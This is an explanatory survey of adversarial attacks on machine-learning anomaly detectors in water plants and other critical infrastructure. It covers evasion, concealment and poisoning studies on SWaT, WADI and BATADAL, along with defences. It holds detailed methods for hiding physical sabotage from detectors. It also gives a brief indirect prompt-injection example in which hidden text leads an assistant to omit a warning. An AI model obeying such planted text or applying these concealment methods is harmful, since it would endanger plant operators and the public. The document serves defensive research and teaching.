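# Adversarial attacks on machine learning in industrial control and critical infrastructure, and the audits and rules that apply

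## Machine learning in industrial control and the ways to attack it

Machine learning software derives its rules from example data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Operators of water plants, power grids and large buildings use it to monitor equipment, to forecast demand or wear, and in some places to adjust the equipment itself. In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately changes the data that a model reads or learns from to make it give a wrong output. In a water plant, this may keep an alarm from sounding while a tank overflows.

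An industrial control system consists of the computers, controllers, sensors and actuators that run a physical process such as water treatment. Industrial control systems make up the largest part of operational technology (OT), which is all hardware and software that monitors or changes physical equipment. OT also includes building ventilation, electronic door locks and rail signalling.

Attackers have done physical harm through OT without attacking a learned model. In 2000 a former employee in Maroochy Shire, Australia, used a laptop and a radio transmitter to take over a sewage system and release a million litres of raw sewage. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, changed the speed of Iranian uranium centrifuges until they broke, while replaying normal readings to deceive the operators. Where a model also monitors the readings, an intruder has to deceive the model as well. Researchers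 have studied how to do that almost entirely on recorded datasets, in simulations and on test beds, which are small working plants built for experiments.

### One loop in a water plant

In a simple example, a sensor measures the water level in a tank and sends the figure to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, robust computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves or breakers. The PLC compares the figure with a set point, the level the operators want, and starts or stops a pump. The pump is an actuator, a device that acts on the process. The water level changes, the sensor sends a new figure, and the cycle repeats. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), such cycles can last from milliseconds to minutes.

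A water company runs many of these loops, often miles apart. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system gathers their readings at a control centre, where operators watch them on a screen called the human-machine interface and can change the set points. A database called the data historian stores readings, commands and the operators' changes. Engineers train models on this archive, and an intruder could do the same. For that reason, *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) includes protecting the historian among its main recommendations.

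Engineers may add a safety instrumented system where a failure could kill people. The system has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, and it brings the process to a safe state, for instance by shutting it down, when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. NIST associates such systems chiefly with chemical works, refineries and nuclear plants, though a water plant might have one around its chlorine store. Engineers traditionally kept the safety system physically separate from the control network, but some newer products allow the two to communicate. In 2017, attackers targeted the safety controllers of an oil and gas plant in Saudi Arabia. According to Cary and Cebul, an error in the malware triggered a shutdown, and without that error the attackers could have caused physical damage. A cyber attack cannot reach a purely mechanical device, such as a pressure relief valve with no network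 connection.

Modbus and DNP3, two protocols that plants still use widely, date from 1979 and 1993. Malikussaid and Sutiyo (2025), in *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race*, point out that both were designed without encryption or any check on who is sending a message. An intruder who has reached the plant network can therefore read sensor values in transit and replace them without breaking into the model's own software.

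### The Purdue levels and the four roles of models

Engineers commonly describe a plant's networks with the Purdue model, which arranges them in levels from the machinery at the bottom to the business offices at the top. The uses in the table below come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with eight other US and foreign agencies.

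| Purdue level | What is there | Uses of machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, pumps, valves | Source of the data from which models learn |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models detect local anomalies, balance loads or help to hold a known safe state |
| 2 | SCADA and operators' screens for one process | Models look for early signs of failing equipment and alert operators |
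| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the historian | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and software agents streamline work; other models analyse plant and office data together to find threats |

The list mixes established and potential uses and does not show how common each one is. It places predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3, close to the equipment, and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

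Across the levels, models fill four roles, and a wrong output does different harm in each. A detector learns how the plant normally behaves and raises an alarm when measurements depart from that; many detectors predict or reconstruct the readings and measure the error. An attacker can make a detector miss an intrusion or raise false alarms until, as Cary and Cebul warn, operators grow numb to the real ones. A forecaster predicts a quantity such as tomorrow's electricity demand or the date when a bearing will wear out, and its errors affect the equipment through the plans people base on its forecasts.

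A controller chooses settings, such as a pump's speed or the temperature of the air that a building's ventilation supplies. Its errors affect the equipment immediately unless a fixed limit stops them. The remaining role is an assistant built on a large language model, which is trained on text and answers in text. It may summarise logs, draft work orders or advise an operator. A bad answer does harm only if a person acts on it or if the assistant has tools that let it act alone.

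The amount of human oversight matters as much as the model's role. An active system is a model that changes equipment settings, or keeps learning from live data, without a person approving each step. A model that sets a pump's speed directly is active, but it would not be if it only suggested a speed for an operator to type in. A detector that retrains itself every night on the day's readings is also active, although it never moves a valve, because anyone who controls the readings can gradually change what it treats as normal. The definition overlaps with that of an agent, which NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) ("super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI) describes as a system that takes in information and acts on its own towards a goal. A self-retraining detector would probably fall outside that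 description, since it only raises alarms.

Most control in a plant involves no machine learning. A PLC typically runs ladder logic, a form of program that an engineer writes and can inspect step by step, and an attacker who wants different behaviour has to alter the program or its inputs. With a learned model, an attacker can also target the training data. A learned model is also harder to inspect than ladder logic. CISA lists the difficulty of explaining a model's decisions among the risks, because it makes it harder to diagnose errors and audit the system properly.

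### Evasion, poisoning, model theft and prompt injection

On 9 November 2026 NIST released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and invited comments until 18 December. NIST (2026) sorts attacks by learning method, by stage of the model's life, and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft concentrates on agents, but research on industrial plants mostly studies attacks on predictive models. The definitions of those attacks here follow the previous edition, NIST (2025).

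In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a model's inputs while the model is in use. Write C(x) for the output that a model gives on input x. The attacker looks for a change δ such that C(x + δ) ≠ C(x), usually while keeping x + δ close to x so that the change attracts no notice. For a neural network, calculus supplies a recipe. The network's error J has a slope with respect to each input, which gives the direction in which a small nudge to that input would increase the error. The fast gradient sign method moves every input by the same small amount ε in its harmful direction:

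x* = x + ε · sign(∇J)

Here ∇J is the list of slopes and x* is the falsified input. *Adversarial Machine Learning Beyond the Image Domain* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a fast but weak attack. Taking many smaller steps and recalculating the slopes after each one makes the attack much stronger.

In a poisoning attack, which comes earlier, the attacker changes the data from which the model learns or tampers with the model's internal parameters. Poisoning can degrade the model's overall performance or, in targeted poisoning, make it fail on a few chosen cases. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later puts the same pattern into the live data to trigger the error, so the attacker needs access both times. A supplier, or someone who has broken into a supplier's systems, can also deliberately deliver a model that already contains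 the fault.

Model theft, which NIST calls model extraction, means obtaining information about a model's design or parameters. The theft does not itself disrupt the physical process, but an intruder with a good copy of a plant's detector can test falsified readings in private until they find a set that the copy does not flag.

In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model follows them instead of its operator's. In the indirect form, the text is in a document or data source that the model consults. For example, a line hidden in a supplier's manual or a maintenance ticket could lead an assistant to leave a warning out of its summary. CISA names prompt injection as a risk specific to AI, in addition to the cybersecurity risks that AI systems share with other software.

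Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, including its design and training data. A black-box attack assumes little or none, though the attacker may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. A gray-box attack assumes partial knowledge. In one black-box method, the attacker trains a substitute model on the target's outputs, constructs a white-box attack against the substitute, and uses the same falsified input on the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses.

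NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical because they use interfaces open to any normal user. That reasoning applies less well to a plant than to a commercial image classifier on the internet, because a detector on a closed control network has no public interface, and an intruder who experiments on it risks setting off the alarm. White-box attacks assume a very strong opponent, and researchers use them mainly to find out how bad the worst case is.

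Engineers can defend a model by training it on falsified examples labelled with the correct answers, testing its predictions under added noise, or using formal methods to verify its output. The first two reduce accuracy, and formal verification requires a lot of computation. No one has a general proof of security for widely used machine learning algorithms, so a defence that stops current attacks may fail against new ones. Anomaly detectors must also miss very few attacks while raising very few false alarms, and NIST reports that trying to do both leaves models more open to manipulation.

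### How an attack on a plant differs from an attack on an image

Most research on evasion developed around images. The attacker in those studies can typically alter every pixel, but only by a small amount. This is called an L∞ limit, a cap on the largest change to any single input. An L0 limit caps the number of inputs that change, but not the size of each change.

Zizzo and colleagues argue that an intruder in a control network always faces an L0 limit, meaning a limit on how many inputs the intruder can change. Encryption protects some fields in the network traffic, and altering certain others produces a malformed message that fails. The intruder can also falsify only the channels they have compromised. In a plant with fifty sensors that might mean three, and those three may have to change a great deal to outweigh the other forty-seven. A defence tuned against small changes to every input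 may therefore be wrong for a plant.

The falsified readings must also agree with physics. Suppose a tank has a base of 10 square metres, water enters at 2 cubic metres an hour, and nothing leaves. The level must rise by 20 centimetres an hour. If an intruder freezes the level reading to hide an overflow but does not control the flow meter, after three hours the reported level will be 60 centimetres below the level implied by the flow. A detector that has learned how flow and level move together can find this discrepancy, even though each reading looks ordinary on its own. To remove it, the intruder must also falsify the flow reading and any other readings that depend on the flow.

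An attack on a plant must keep working as new readings arrive every few seconds, whereas an adversarial image needs to fool a classifier only once. Zizzo and colleagues used a detector that keeps a running total of its prediction errors. At each step, it adds only the part of the error that is more than one standard deviation above the normal average, and it sounds an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Small errors above that margin add up if they persist, but a manipulation that keeps every error within the margin adds nothing to the total. Malikussaid and Sutiyo describe the general tactic as "low-and-slow", in which the attacker shifts a sensor value over hours so that each point stays within the normal range.

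Finally, the attacker wants to cause a physical effect. Cary and Cebul distinguish direct manipulation, in which the intruder sends harmful commands to the equipment or rewrites a controller's program, from indirect manipulation, in which false data lead the controller or the operators to do the damage. For example, a pipeline controller that receives false low-pressure readings will raise the pressure, perhaps past the safe limit. In either case, the intruder must also stop people from intervening in time and know the process well, including how much pressure bursts the pipe, which pumps feed that section, and which safety devices could prevent the damage. Past intruders have spent as long as seven months inside a target before acting.

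Zizzo and colleagues tested these constraints on recordings from the first stage of SWaT, a water treatment test bed. This stage has one tank, an inlet valve, two pumps, a flow sensor and a level sensor. They trained a neural network on normal operation to predict the next readings. In the data they examined, it detected all three attacks, which aimed to overflow the tank, burst a pipe and run the tank too low. The team then acted as an intruder trying to hide the overflow, who could alter the pump and valve signals on their way to the detector but not the sensor readings. They calculated the false signals for the whole attack at once, so that the rising water looked like the expected result of what the pumps and valve appeared to be doing. The prediction error totals for both sensors stayed below the alarm threshold, but the error jumped when the true signals returned.

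The result shows that an intruder can hide an overflow without touching the sensor that measures it. But the conditions favoured the simulated intruder, who knew both the detector and the plant's behaviour perfectly. The team found the knowledge of the plant's behaviour crucial. The data were also a recording, so no operator could notice a mismatch between the pumps and the water level. Zizzo and colleagues say a realistic study must specify the human observer, among other things, since a change large enough to fool a detector may be obvious to a person. In a power grid the observer may matter less, because events there can happen faster than people can react.

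### Critical infrastructure and the rules that may apply

Critical infrastructure means the facilities and services whose loss would seriously harm a country's safety, health or economy. The United States recognises sixteen sectors, including energy, water and wastewater, dams, chemicals, transport, health care and nuclear reactors. Private companies own and run many of these facilities, so governments have to protect them largely through rules and advice. The sectors also depend on one another. In an example from NIST, a failed communications link leaves a grid operator unable to monitor and control equipment. This forces a large generator offline and leads to a blackout, which stops water treatment and pipelines that run on electricity.

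Four kinds of instrument affect how operators use machine learning in industrial control and critical infrastructure. A law is a rule that a legislature has passed and courts can enforce. A mandatory standard is a detailed set of technical requirements that a law or regulator compels operators to meet. In a security audit, someone other than the operator's own staff examines whether required protections exist and work. Voluntary guidance is advice that an operator is free to ignore. It includes NIST's taxonomy of attacks, which NIST states has no force of law.

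## Water treatment: hiding an intrusion from an anomaly detector

The hidden overflow on SWaT involved one tank and two sensors. A treatment plant has dozens of sensors, and a detector that monitors them all has many more chances to find a reading that does not fit. Much of the research on how an intruder might still escape notice concerns reconstruction-based detectors.

### How reconstruction-based detection works

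Engineers train this kind of detector only on records of normal operation, so it needs no examples of attacks, which plants can hardly collect without damaging equipment. A common type is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the readings from them. Those numbers are too few to hold a direct copy, so the network has to learn how the readings depend on one another, for instance that the tank level rises when the inlet valve is open and the outlet pump is off. The network rebuilds normal readings accurately and abnormal ones less so.

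Write dᵢ for the difference between the reading of sensor i and the network's version of it. With n sensors, the reconstruction error is the average of the squared differences:

ε = (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n

The detector raises an alarm when ε exceeds a threshold θ. Suppose a plant has five sensors, with all readings scaled from 0 to 1, and θ is 0.01. An intruder is draining a tank. The level reading differs from the network's version by 0.30, and the other four readings differ by 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01. The squares of these differences add up to 0.091, so their average, ε, is 0.0182 and the alarm sounds. If the intruder falsifies the level reading so that it differs by only 0.10, ε falls to 0.0022 and the alarm does not sound. The level reading still differs by at least five times as much as any other, but averaging the squares over all five sensors keeps ε below θ.

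Erba, Taormina and colleagues carried out the central experiment on such detectors in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2020). The detector they attacked had its threshold set so that only 0.5% of the errors on normal training data exceeded it. It also averaged the reconstruction error ε over a short period so that a momentary glitch would not set it off. A lower threshold would raise more false alarms, so in practice an intruder can always cause some error without triggering an alarm.

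### The SWaT, WADI and BATADAL datasets

Most of the experiments use three datasets: SWaT, WADI and BATADAL. SWaT and WADI were recorded on test beds of the same names at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. BATADAL comes from a competition in 2016 and 2017 whose organisers simulated a water network and a series of attacks on it. SWaT covers water treatment, and the other two cover distribution.

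| Dataset | Plant | Normal operation | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Small working treatment plant with six stages | 7 days, 51 sensors and actuators | 36 in 4 days |
| WADI | Small working distribution network with reservoir and consumer tanks | 14 days, 82 sensors in the two stages that Erba and colleagues used | 15 in 2 days |
| BATADAL | Simulated network with seven tanks, eleven pumps and nine PLCs | 365 simulated days, 43 variables | 14 in two sets |

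Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, tested detectors on SWaT, BATADAL and WADI and noticed differences between real and simulated data. Many SWaT measurements had drifted between the training days and the attack days, and would have caused a stream of false alarms if the team had not removed them. The simulated BATADAL measurements hardly drifted. In one BATADAL attack, an overfull tank returns to its usual cycle at once, although a real tank would need time to get rid of the extra water. The detectors did worst on WADI, whose builders told the team about faulty and noisy sensors. Kravchik and Shabtai think WADI is probably closest to conditions at a real utility.

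The people who staged the SWaT attacks usually did not try to hide the effects, so a high detection score on SWaT shows that a detector can find attacks whose effects are not hidden.

### False data for the detector alone

In the experiment by Erba and colleagues, the intruder is already tampering with the physical process and wants to hide the effects. The intruder sits between the PLCs and the SCADA system, which passes readings to the detector, so any value the intruder changes there reaches the detector but not the PLCs.

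The team compared three ways of choosing the false values. In a replay attack, the intruder sends readings recorded at the same hour on an earlier day, which requires no knowledge of the detector and no computation. In a white-box attack, the intruder knows the network, its threshold θ and its current state. A program finds the sensor with the largest error, tries values from that sensor's normal range and keeps the one that lowers ε the most. It repeats these steps until ε falls below θ or it reaches its limit on attempts.

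The black-box intruder knows only that the plant uses a reconstruction-based detector. The intruder records normal traffic, trains a separate autoencoder on it, and passes the abnormal readings through that network, which makes them resemble normal operation. The intruder then rounds the values for pumps and valves to "on" or "off". Unlike most black-box attackers in the literature, this one never risks submitting trial inputs to the target.

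Erba and colleagues measured recall, the share of moments under attack that the detector flags. Without concealment, recall was 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI, so the detector already missed 40% and 32% of those moments. The table shows recall after concealment.

| Sensors under the intruder's control | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, all 43 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| BATADAL, 25 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
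| BATADAL, 4 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| BATADAL, those of one PLC | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| WADI, all 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| WADI, 30 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| WADI, 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| WADI, those of one PLC | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

An intruder who controls every sensor can hide an attack simply by replaying recorded readings. With only 25 of the 43 BATADAL sensors, replay is worse than no concealment, because the recorded values contradict the live ones and the detector flags 94% of the attack. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails when the intruder controls less than about 95% of the sensors. On WADI, however, replaying just four sensors lowered recall from 0.68 to 0.44.

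The most striking result is the drop in recall from 0.68 to 0.12 when the attack altered only four of WADI's 82 sensors. It depends on full knowledge of the detector and a favourable choice of sensors, because the team picked the ones that the unrestricted attack had altered most often. A real intruder could use only the equipment they had broken into. The single-PLC rows model that case, and there the white-box attack on WADI did equally well. The black-box attack left recall at 0.36, about half its original value. When the black-box intruder could also read only that PLC's sensors, recall was 0.45.

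Recall counts moments rather than whole attacks, which makes the results harder for an operator to interpret. If a detector flags 12% of a twenty-minute attack, the alarm sounds for more than two minutes, which may be enough to alert the operator. But an average recall of 0.12 could also mean that a few attacks set off long alarms and the rest went undetected.

The black-box method also worked on detectors with other designs. When the intruder controlled all the BATADAL sensors, the method reduced recall from 0.63 to 0.12 for a detector built on an LSTM, a network with a memory for sequences, and from 0.67 to 0.18 for one built on a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns. The intruder needed about 5 milliseconds to compute each set of false WADI readings, well within the one second between the plant's real readings.

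Erba and colleagues then installed the detector on the WADI test bed itself. They trained it on 15 hours of normal operation, and it raised two ten-minute false alarms in a further seven hours without attacks. They then repeated five manipulations from the dataset, lasting between one and 22 minutes. The detector caught four of the five when they were not concealed, and none when they were concealed by either the white-box or the black-box method. This is some of the best evidence that the attack is fast enough for a running plant. It does not show that an intruder could gain the necessary access, because the team gave the attacker all the sensors and simulated the falsification instead of intercepting live traffic.

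### The same false data for detector and controller

Kravchik and Shabtai had reached nearly the opposite conclusion the year before. Their intruder knows everything about the detector but has less access, and can falsify only the readings that the sensors send to the PLC. The PLC and the detector receive the same false reading, so it must both cause the PLC to damage the plant and agree with the detector's prediction.

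Researchers took eighteen SWaT attacks that relied on falsified sensor readings and searched for versions that the detector would miss. In one attack, a false high level reading causes a tank to run too low. When the detector modelled only that level, the search found readings that stayed high and raised no alarm. After the researchers added one more measurement to the model, the search could satisfy the detector only by moving the level reading back to where the model expected it, which would no longer cause the tank to run low. In another attack, on a flow sensor, the search failed even against a model of one measurement. When the researchers capped the size of the changes at a small value, the search failed every time. Adding random noise to the detector's inputs made evasion even harder because the intruder could not predict the noise.

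Kravchik and Shabtai attribute this to the laws of physics and the PLC's own logic, which leave an attacker much less freedom than when altering an image. Their argument that operators can trust such detectors goes further than the evidence allows. As they acknowledge, the study covers only attacks already in the dataset, and they could not check how the real plant would have responded to the altered readings. Failing to find a successful false reading also does not prove that none exists.

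The two studies disagree mainly because they differ in whether the PLC and the detector receive the same false reading. In one of the BATADAL attacks, the intruder sends a PLC a false low reading for a tank, so the PLC keeps a valve open and the tank overflows. Meanwhile, the intruder sends the SCADA system a recording of normal levels. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) similarly describes earlier attacks on autoencoders in water distribution as using one false value for the PLC and another for the detector. Without a separate value for the detector, the same false reading has to both mislead the PLC and avoid detection.

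Kravchik and Shabtai consider an intruder who tampers with the sensors more realistic, because many utilities have sensors scattered over a wide area and a PLC in a guarded building. But Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, point out that the historian server is the natural place for a detector, and that an intruder can falsify data on its way there from the PLC. Stuxnet's replay of normal readings is a real precedent for sending the detector different data from the controller. Both kinds of intruder are plausible, and which of them a detector can resist depends on where it is placed. If the detector reads the same signal as the controller, the intruder has the harder task of deceiving both with the same false data, at least until the intruder takes over the PLC itself.

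In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues extended their earlier work on the first stage of SWaT to a wider range of attacks. They assumed an intruder who controls only the data sent to the detector, and asked how few sensors the intruder would need to control. The detector was an LSTM that predicts the next reading from previous ones. In one simple method, the intruder runs a copy of the model and sends its prediction as the next reading, which reduces the error on that sensor to zero. When this was not enough because the attack also disturbed sensors outside the intruder's control, the researchers optimised the false data over the whole length of the attack.

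On average, the intruder needed 2.87 of 12 sensors when the detector monitored only continuous measurements, and 3.74 of 26 sensors and actuators when it also monitored on-off states. A single flow sensor was enough to hide one of the attacks. These figures assume that the intruder knows the detector completely and can predict everything the plant will do except sensor noise. They support Erba and colleagues' most important point, that an intruder with a separate channel to the detector does not need many sensors.

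One experiment weakens the broader claim that physics forces an intruder to choose between doing harm and staying hidden. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) built a liquid-mixing test bed controlled by a Siemens PLC and trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. They rewarded the attacker for wearing out the equipment and spoiling the product without setting off an alarm. One part of the program chose when to act, and another chose the disturbance, which was mostly interference with the timing of signals between the PLC and the field devices.

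Against five types of neural-network detector, the attack reduced recall by 17 to 28% when the attacker knew nothing about the detector, by 29 to 69% with partial knowledge, and by up to 99.95% with full knowledge. The attacker could therefore damage a real process while evading detection. The harm came from small, badly timed disturbances, rather than from one large false reading as in Kravchik and Shabtai's case. Pasikhani and colleagues expect the method to work best in batch processes such as blending, dosing and filtration, where ordinary variation can mask small delays, and to be harder to use in fast safety loops. The results were also modest when the attacker knew nothing about the detector, which still caught most of what it had caught before.

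### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds correctly labelled falsified examples to the training data, so it suits supervised classifiers, which learn from records that people have labelled "normal" or "attack". Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial attacks on machine learning cybersecurity defences in Industrial Control Systems*, tried this defence on data from a small power-system test bed. They used a saliency-map attack, which measures how strongly each input affects the classifier's output and alters only the most influential inputs. The falsified samples lowered the performance of two classifiers based on decision trees by 6 and 11 percentage points. Performance improved after the team added some of them to the training data.

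Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) applied the saliency-map method to SWaT in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*. They generated 112,480 falsified samples from the recording of the 36 attacks, combined them with 410,400 records of normal operation, and trained three classifiers on the combined data. The classifiers reached 95% accuracy on the attack recording.

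The team emphasises that it never trained the classifiers directly on that recording, but the falsified samples were altered copies of it, so the test did not involve unfamiliar attacks. High accuracy is also easy to reach on this test, because only 53,900 of the 449,919 records belong to attacks and a program that labelled everything "normal" would score 88%. The study suggests that falsified samples can stand in for scarce attack data, but it gives little reason to think the classifiers would withstand an intruder who designs new false readings against them.

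According to Erba and colleagues, adversarial training does not apply to reconstruction-based detectors, because these learn only from normal data and the defender has no examples of attacks. Defenders can partly solve this by producing their own examples, as Pasikhani and colleagues did when they reused their trained attacker to strengthen neural-network detectors. Even with such examples, full replay attacks remain a problem, because every false reading is a genuine normal reading from another day. A detector trained to treat those readings as an attack would also raise the alarm on ordinary days.

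### Physics-based checks

A physics-based check compares the readings with what must be true of the plant, as in the tank whose level has to match its inflow. An engineer can write the rule down, or a model can infer it from data, but an inferred rule may not be the physical one. Erba and Tippenhauer tested four published detectors that did not use deep learning by feeding them false signals that break physical rules. They held sensor readings at their average, generated random noise with the right average and spread, and replayed old data.

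Three of the four detectors failed to catch such signals reliably. Even constant values, which a person would notice as a flat line on a chart, sometimes reduced recall to zero. These detectors had scored well on the standard datasets without learning the physics that supposedly made them hard to fool. The fourth withstood the attacks, which Erba and Tippenhauer attribute to the kinds of consistency it checks, such as agreement between sensors and continuity over time. An intruder who knows how the detector works may have more success. *White-box Concealment Attacks Against Anomaly Detectors for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2023) reports complete evasion of a wide range of detectors, including types that work on different principles from neural networks.

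Even a correct rule cannot expose an intruder who falsifies every quantity in the equation consistently. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) shows how this might work, using a simplified model of the process that adds fluoride to drinking water. The intruder first builds a model of the process, then changes the control signals and adjusts the sensor signals to hide the effect. The operators see the fluoride level they asked for while the plant holds it at a different level.

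Small changes can also escape detection, because sensors are noisy and every rule needs some tolerance. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that a flexible network may reproduce a slightly falsified reading almost as well as a true one, and that one well-known autoencoder detector performs poorly on attacks that stay within two standard deviations of normal data.

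One response is to check which readings the error comes from as well as how large it is. In the five-sensor example, the falsified level reading still accounts for 0.10 of a total absolute error of 0.16, or 63%, even though the average is well below the threshold. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) describes a detector that measures how much of the error falls on the data that a known attack alters, in that case the timing of network packets. An intruder who learned of the check could try to spread the error more evenly, but this is harder if they control few sensors. The detector's designers also have to assume in advance which readings the intruder will change.

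### Independent sensors

An intruder who controls every reading can replay a normal day, so a defender needs some measurement the intruder cannot change. Erba and Tippenhauer compare this attack to replaying old footage from a security camera in a public place. Anyone who can see the weather for themselves can tell that the footage is false. In a water plant, a separate flow meter or pressure gauge could provide that independent check, and Kravchik and Shabtai's experiment suggests that one extra measurement can matter a great deal.

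*Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) tests an anomaly detector on data from a hydraulic test rig with 17 measurement channels. Other models used the data to predict the condition of the rig's cooler, valve, pump and pressure accumulator. The detector flagged 82.8% of random changes to a single channel. The study also covers an intruder who controls one to four channels and can rescale or shift each of them. For 64.7% of the combinations of channels and predictions, this intruder could make small changes that altered the prediction but left the detector's error essentially unchanged.

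This is because each channel gives the intruder two adjustments, so four channels give eight, and this detector monitored only eight combinations of the data. When the intruder has more adjustments than the detector has combinations, some mixture of them can leave all the detector's measurements unchanged. A version that monitored all 85 features had no such blind spots. In practice, attacks aimed at a particular prediction produced falsely reassuring results in only 12 to 17% of cases, and about half of all attempts raised an alarm.

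Chebolu and colleagues also developed a score that ranks groups of channels by how little an intruder would have to reveal to do harm. A defender can use it to look for weak points before buying equipment. In ten checks guided by the score, they found a median of four real failures, compared with none when they checked in random order. A simpler ranking, based only on how strongly each group affects the prediction, did about as well. In a separate test on crop records, six combinations of data sources had harmful blind spots. A direct check on fertiliser use reduced the number to two, and a further check on acreage removed the rest. No one has repeated this exercise on a water plant.

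A second sensor is independent only if its data take a separate route. If both sensors report through the same PLC, an intruder who controls the PLC can falsify both. Cryptographically authenticating each reading would prevent an intruder from rewriting it in transit. Erba and colleagues expect that authenticating all the sensors would eventually stop their attack at the process level, but would also impair normal operation. An intruder could still break into the historian or the computer that runs the detector. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes another way to get around authentication when the detector monitors network traffic, in which the attacker leaves every value intact and changes only when the data arrive.

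These measures don't physically stop an attack, so they help only if an alarm leads someone to intervene in time. Water plants still depend heavily on people for that. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* surveys real incidents and concludes that manual intervention has prevented contamination so far.

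## Retrained detectors: corrupting the data they learn from

An intruder who evades a detector has to keep falsifying readings throughout the attack. If operators regularly retrain the detector on recent data, the intruder can instead corrupt that data beforehand so that the detector treats the attack as normal.

### Why operators retrain plant models

A model of normal operation describes the plant as it was when engineers recorded the training data. Later, pumps wear, water gets colder in winter and operators change set points. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) calls such changes concept drift and distinguishes abrupt, gradual, incremental and recurring forms. For example, a new pump would cause abrupt drift, and the seasons cause recurring drift.

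A detector that nobody updates then raises false alarms. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, measured this on the SWaT water treatment data. They set a threshold on the errors of five detectors so that only 1% of the normal training records exceeded it. In the later recording, four of the five detectors exceeded it on 78 to 80% of the normal records. The fifth, which derives its own model of the process from normal operation, exceeded it on 1.3%.

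*Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends that a detector that finds a lasting change in the plant should stop judging anomalies, retrain on the new conditions and then resume. This deals with the false alarms the change would cause, but an intruder who can fake such a change could suspend detection for a while and choose the data the detector retrains on.

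### How small steps move the alarm limit

Suppose a detector's alarm limit is 1.5 times the largest error in its latest training data. That error is 1.0 at first, so the limit starts at 1.5. The operators discard any data that raised an alarm and retrain on the rest. In each round, an attacker adds a reading whose error is 1.4 times the previous largest.

| Round | Error the attacker adds | Limit at the time | Limit after retraining |
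|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 2.10 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 2.10 | 2.94 |
| 3 | 2.74 | 2.94 | 4.12 |
| 4 | 3.84 | 4.12 | 5.76 |

After n rounds the limit is 1.5 × 1.4ⁿ. After four rounds, an attack with an error of 5, more than three times the original limit, raises no alarm. If the detector retrains every night, this takes four days. A more cautious attacker who raised the error by only 10% each round would need about fourteen rounds to get almost as far.

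Discarding data that raised alarms does not help, because every false reading stays below the alarm limit in force at the time. Comparing each retrained detector with the previous version shows only a modest change. Operators need a fixed reference set of recordings that engineers have checked and stored where neither the retraining process nor an intruder on the plant network can alter them.

Suppose the reference set contains normal records with a largest error of 1.0 and a staged attack with an error of 2.0. The original detector catches the staged attack. After the first round, the limit rises to 2.1 and the detector misses it, so the detector fails the test three rounds before the attacker is ready. Counting false alarms on the normal records would not reveal the problem, because a looser detector raises fewer of them. But the operators could notice that the limit calculated from those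 records is still 1.5.

In this example, only the limit changes. A detector may instead keep its limit while retraining shifts its predictions towards the attack. The same test works in that case, because the error on the staged attack shrinks.

### Poisoning a detector through one sensor

Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) carried out this kind of attack on autoencoders in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*. Their intruder controls one sensor, whose false readings reach both the PLC and the detector. Kravchik and Shabtai had found that an intruder in this position could seldom do harm undetected. Poisoning is a way around that limit. The operators periodically retrain the detector only on data that raised no alarm, and the intruder knows both the detector and the retraining schedule.

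The intruder prepares for one specific attack, such as reporting a low water level so that the PLC overfills a tank. The poisoned data must not raise an alarm, and the retrained detector must not start raising false alarms on genuine data, because those would draw attention.

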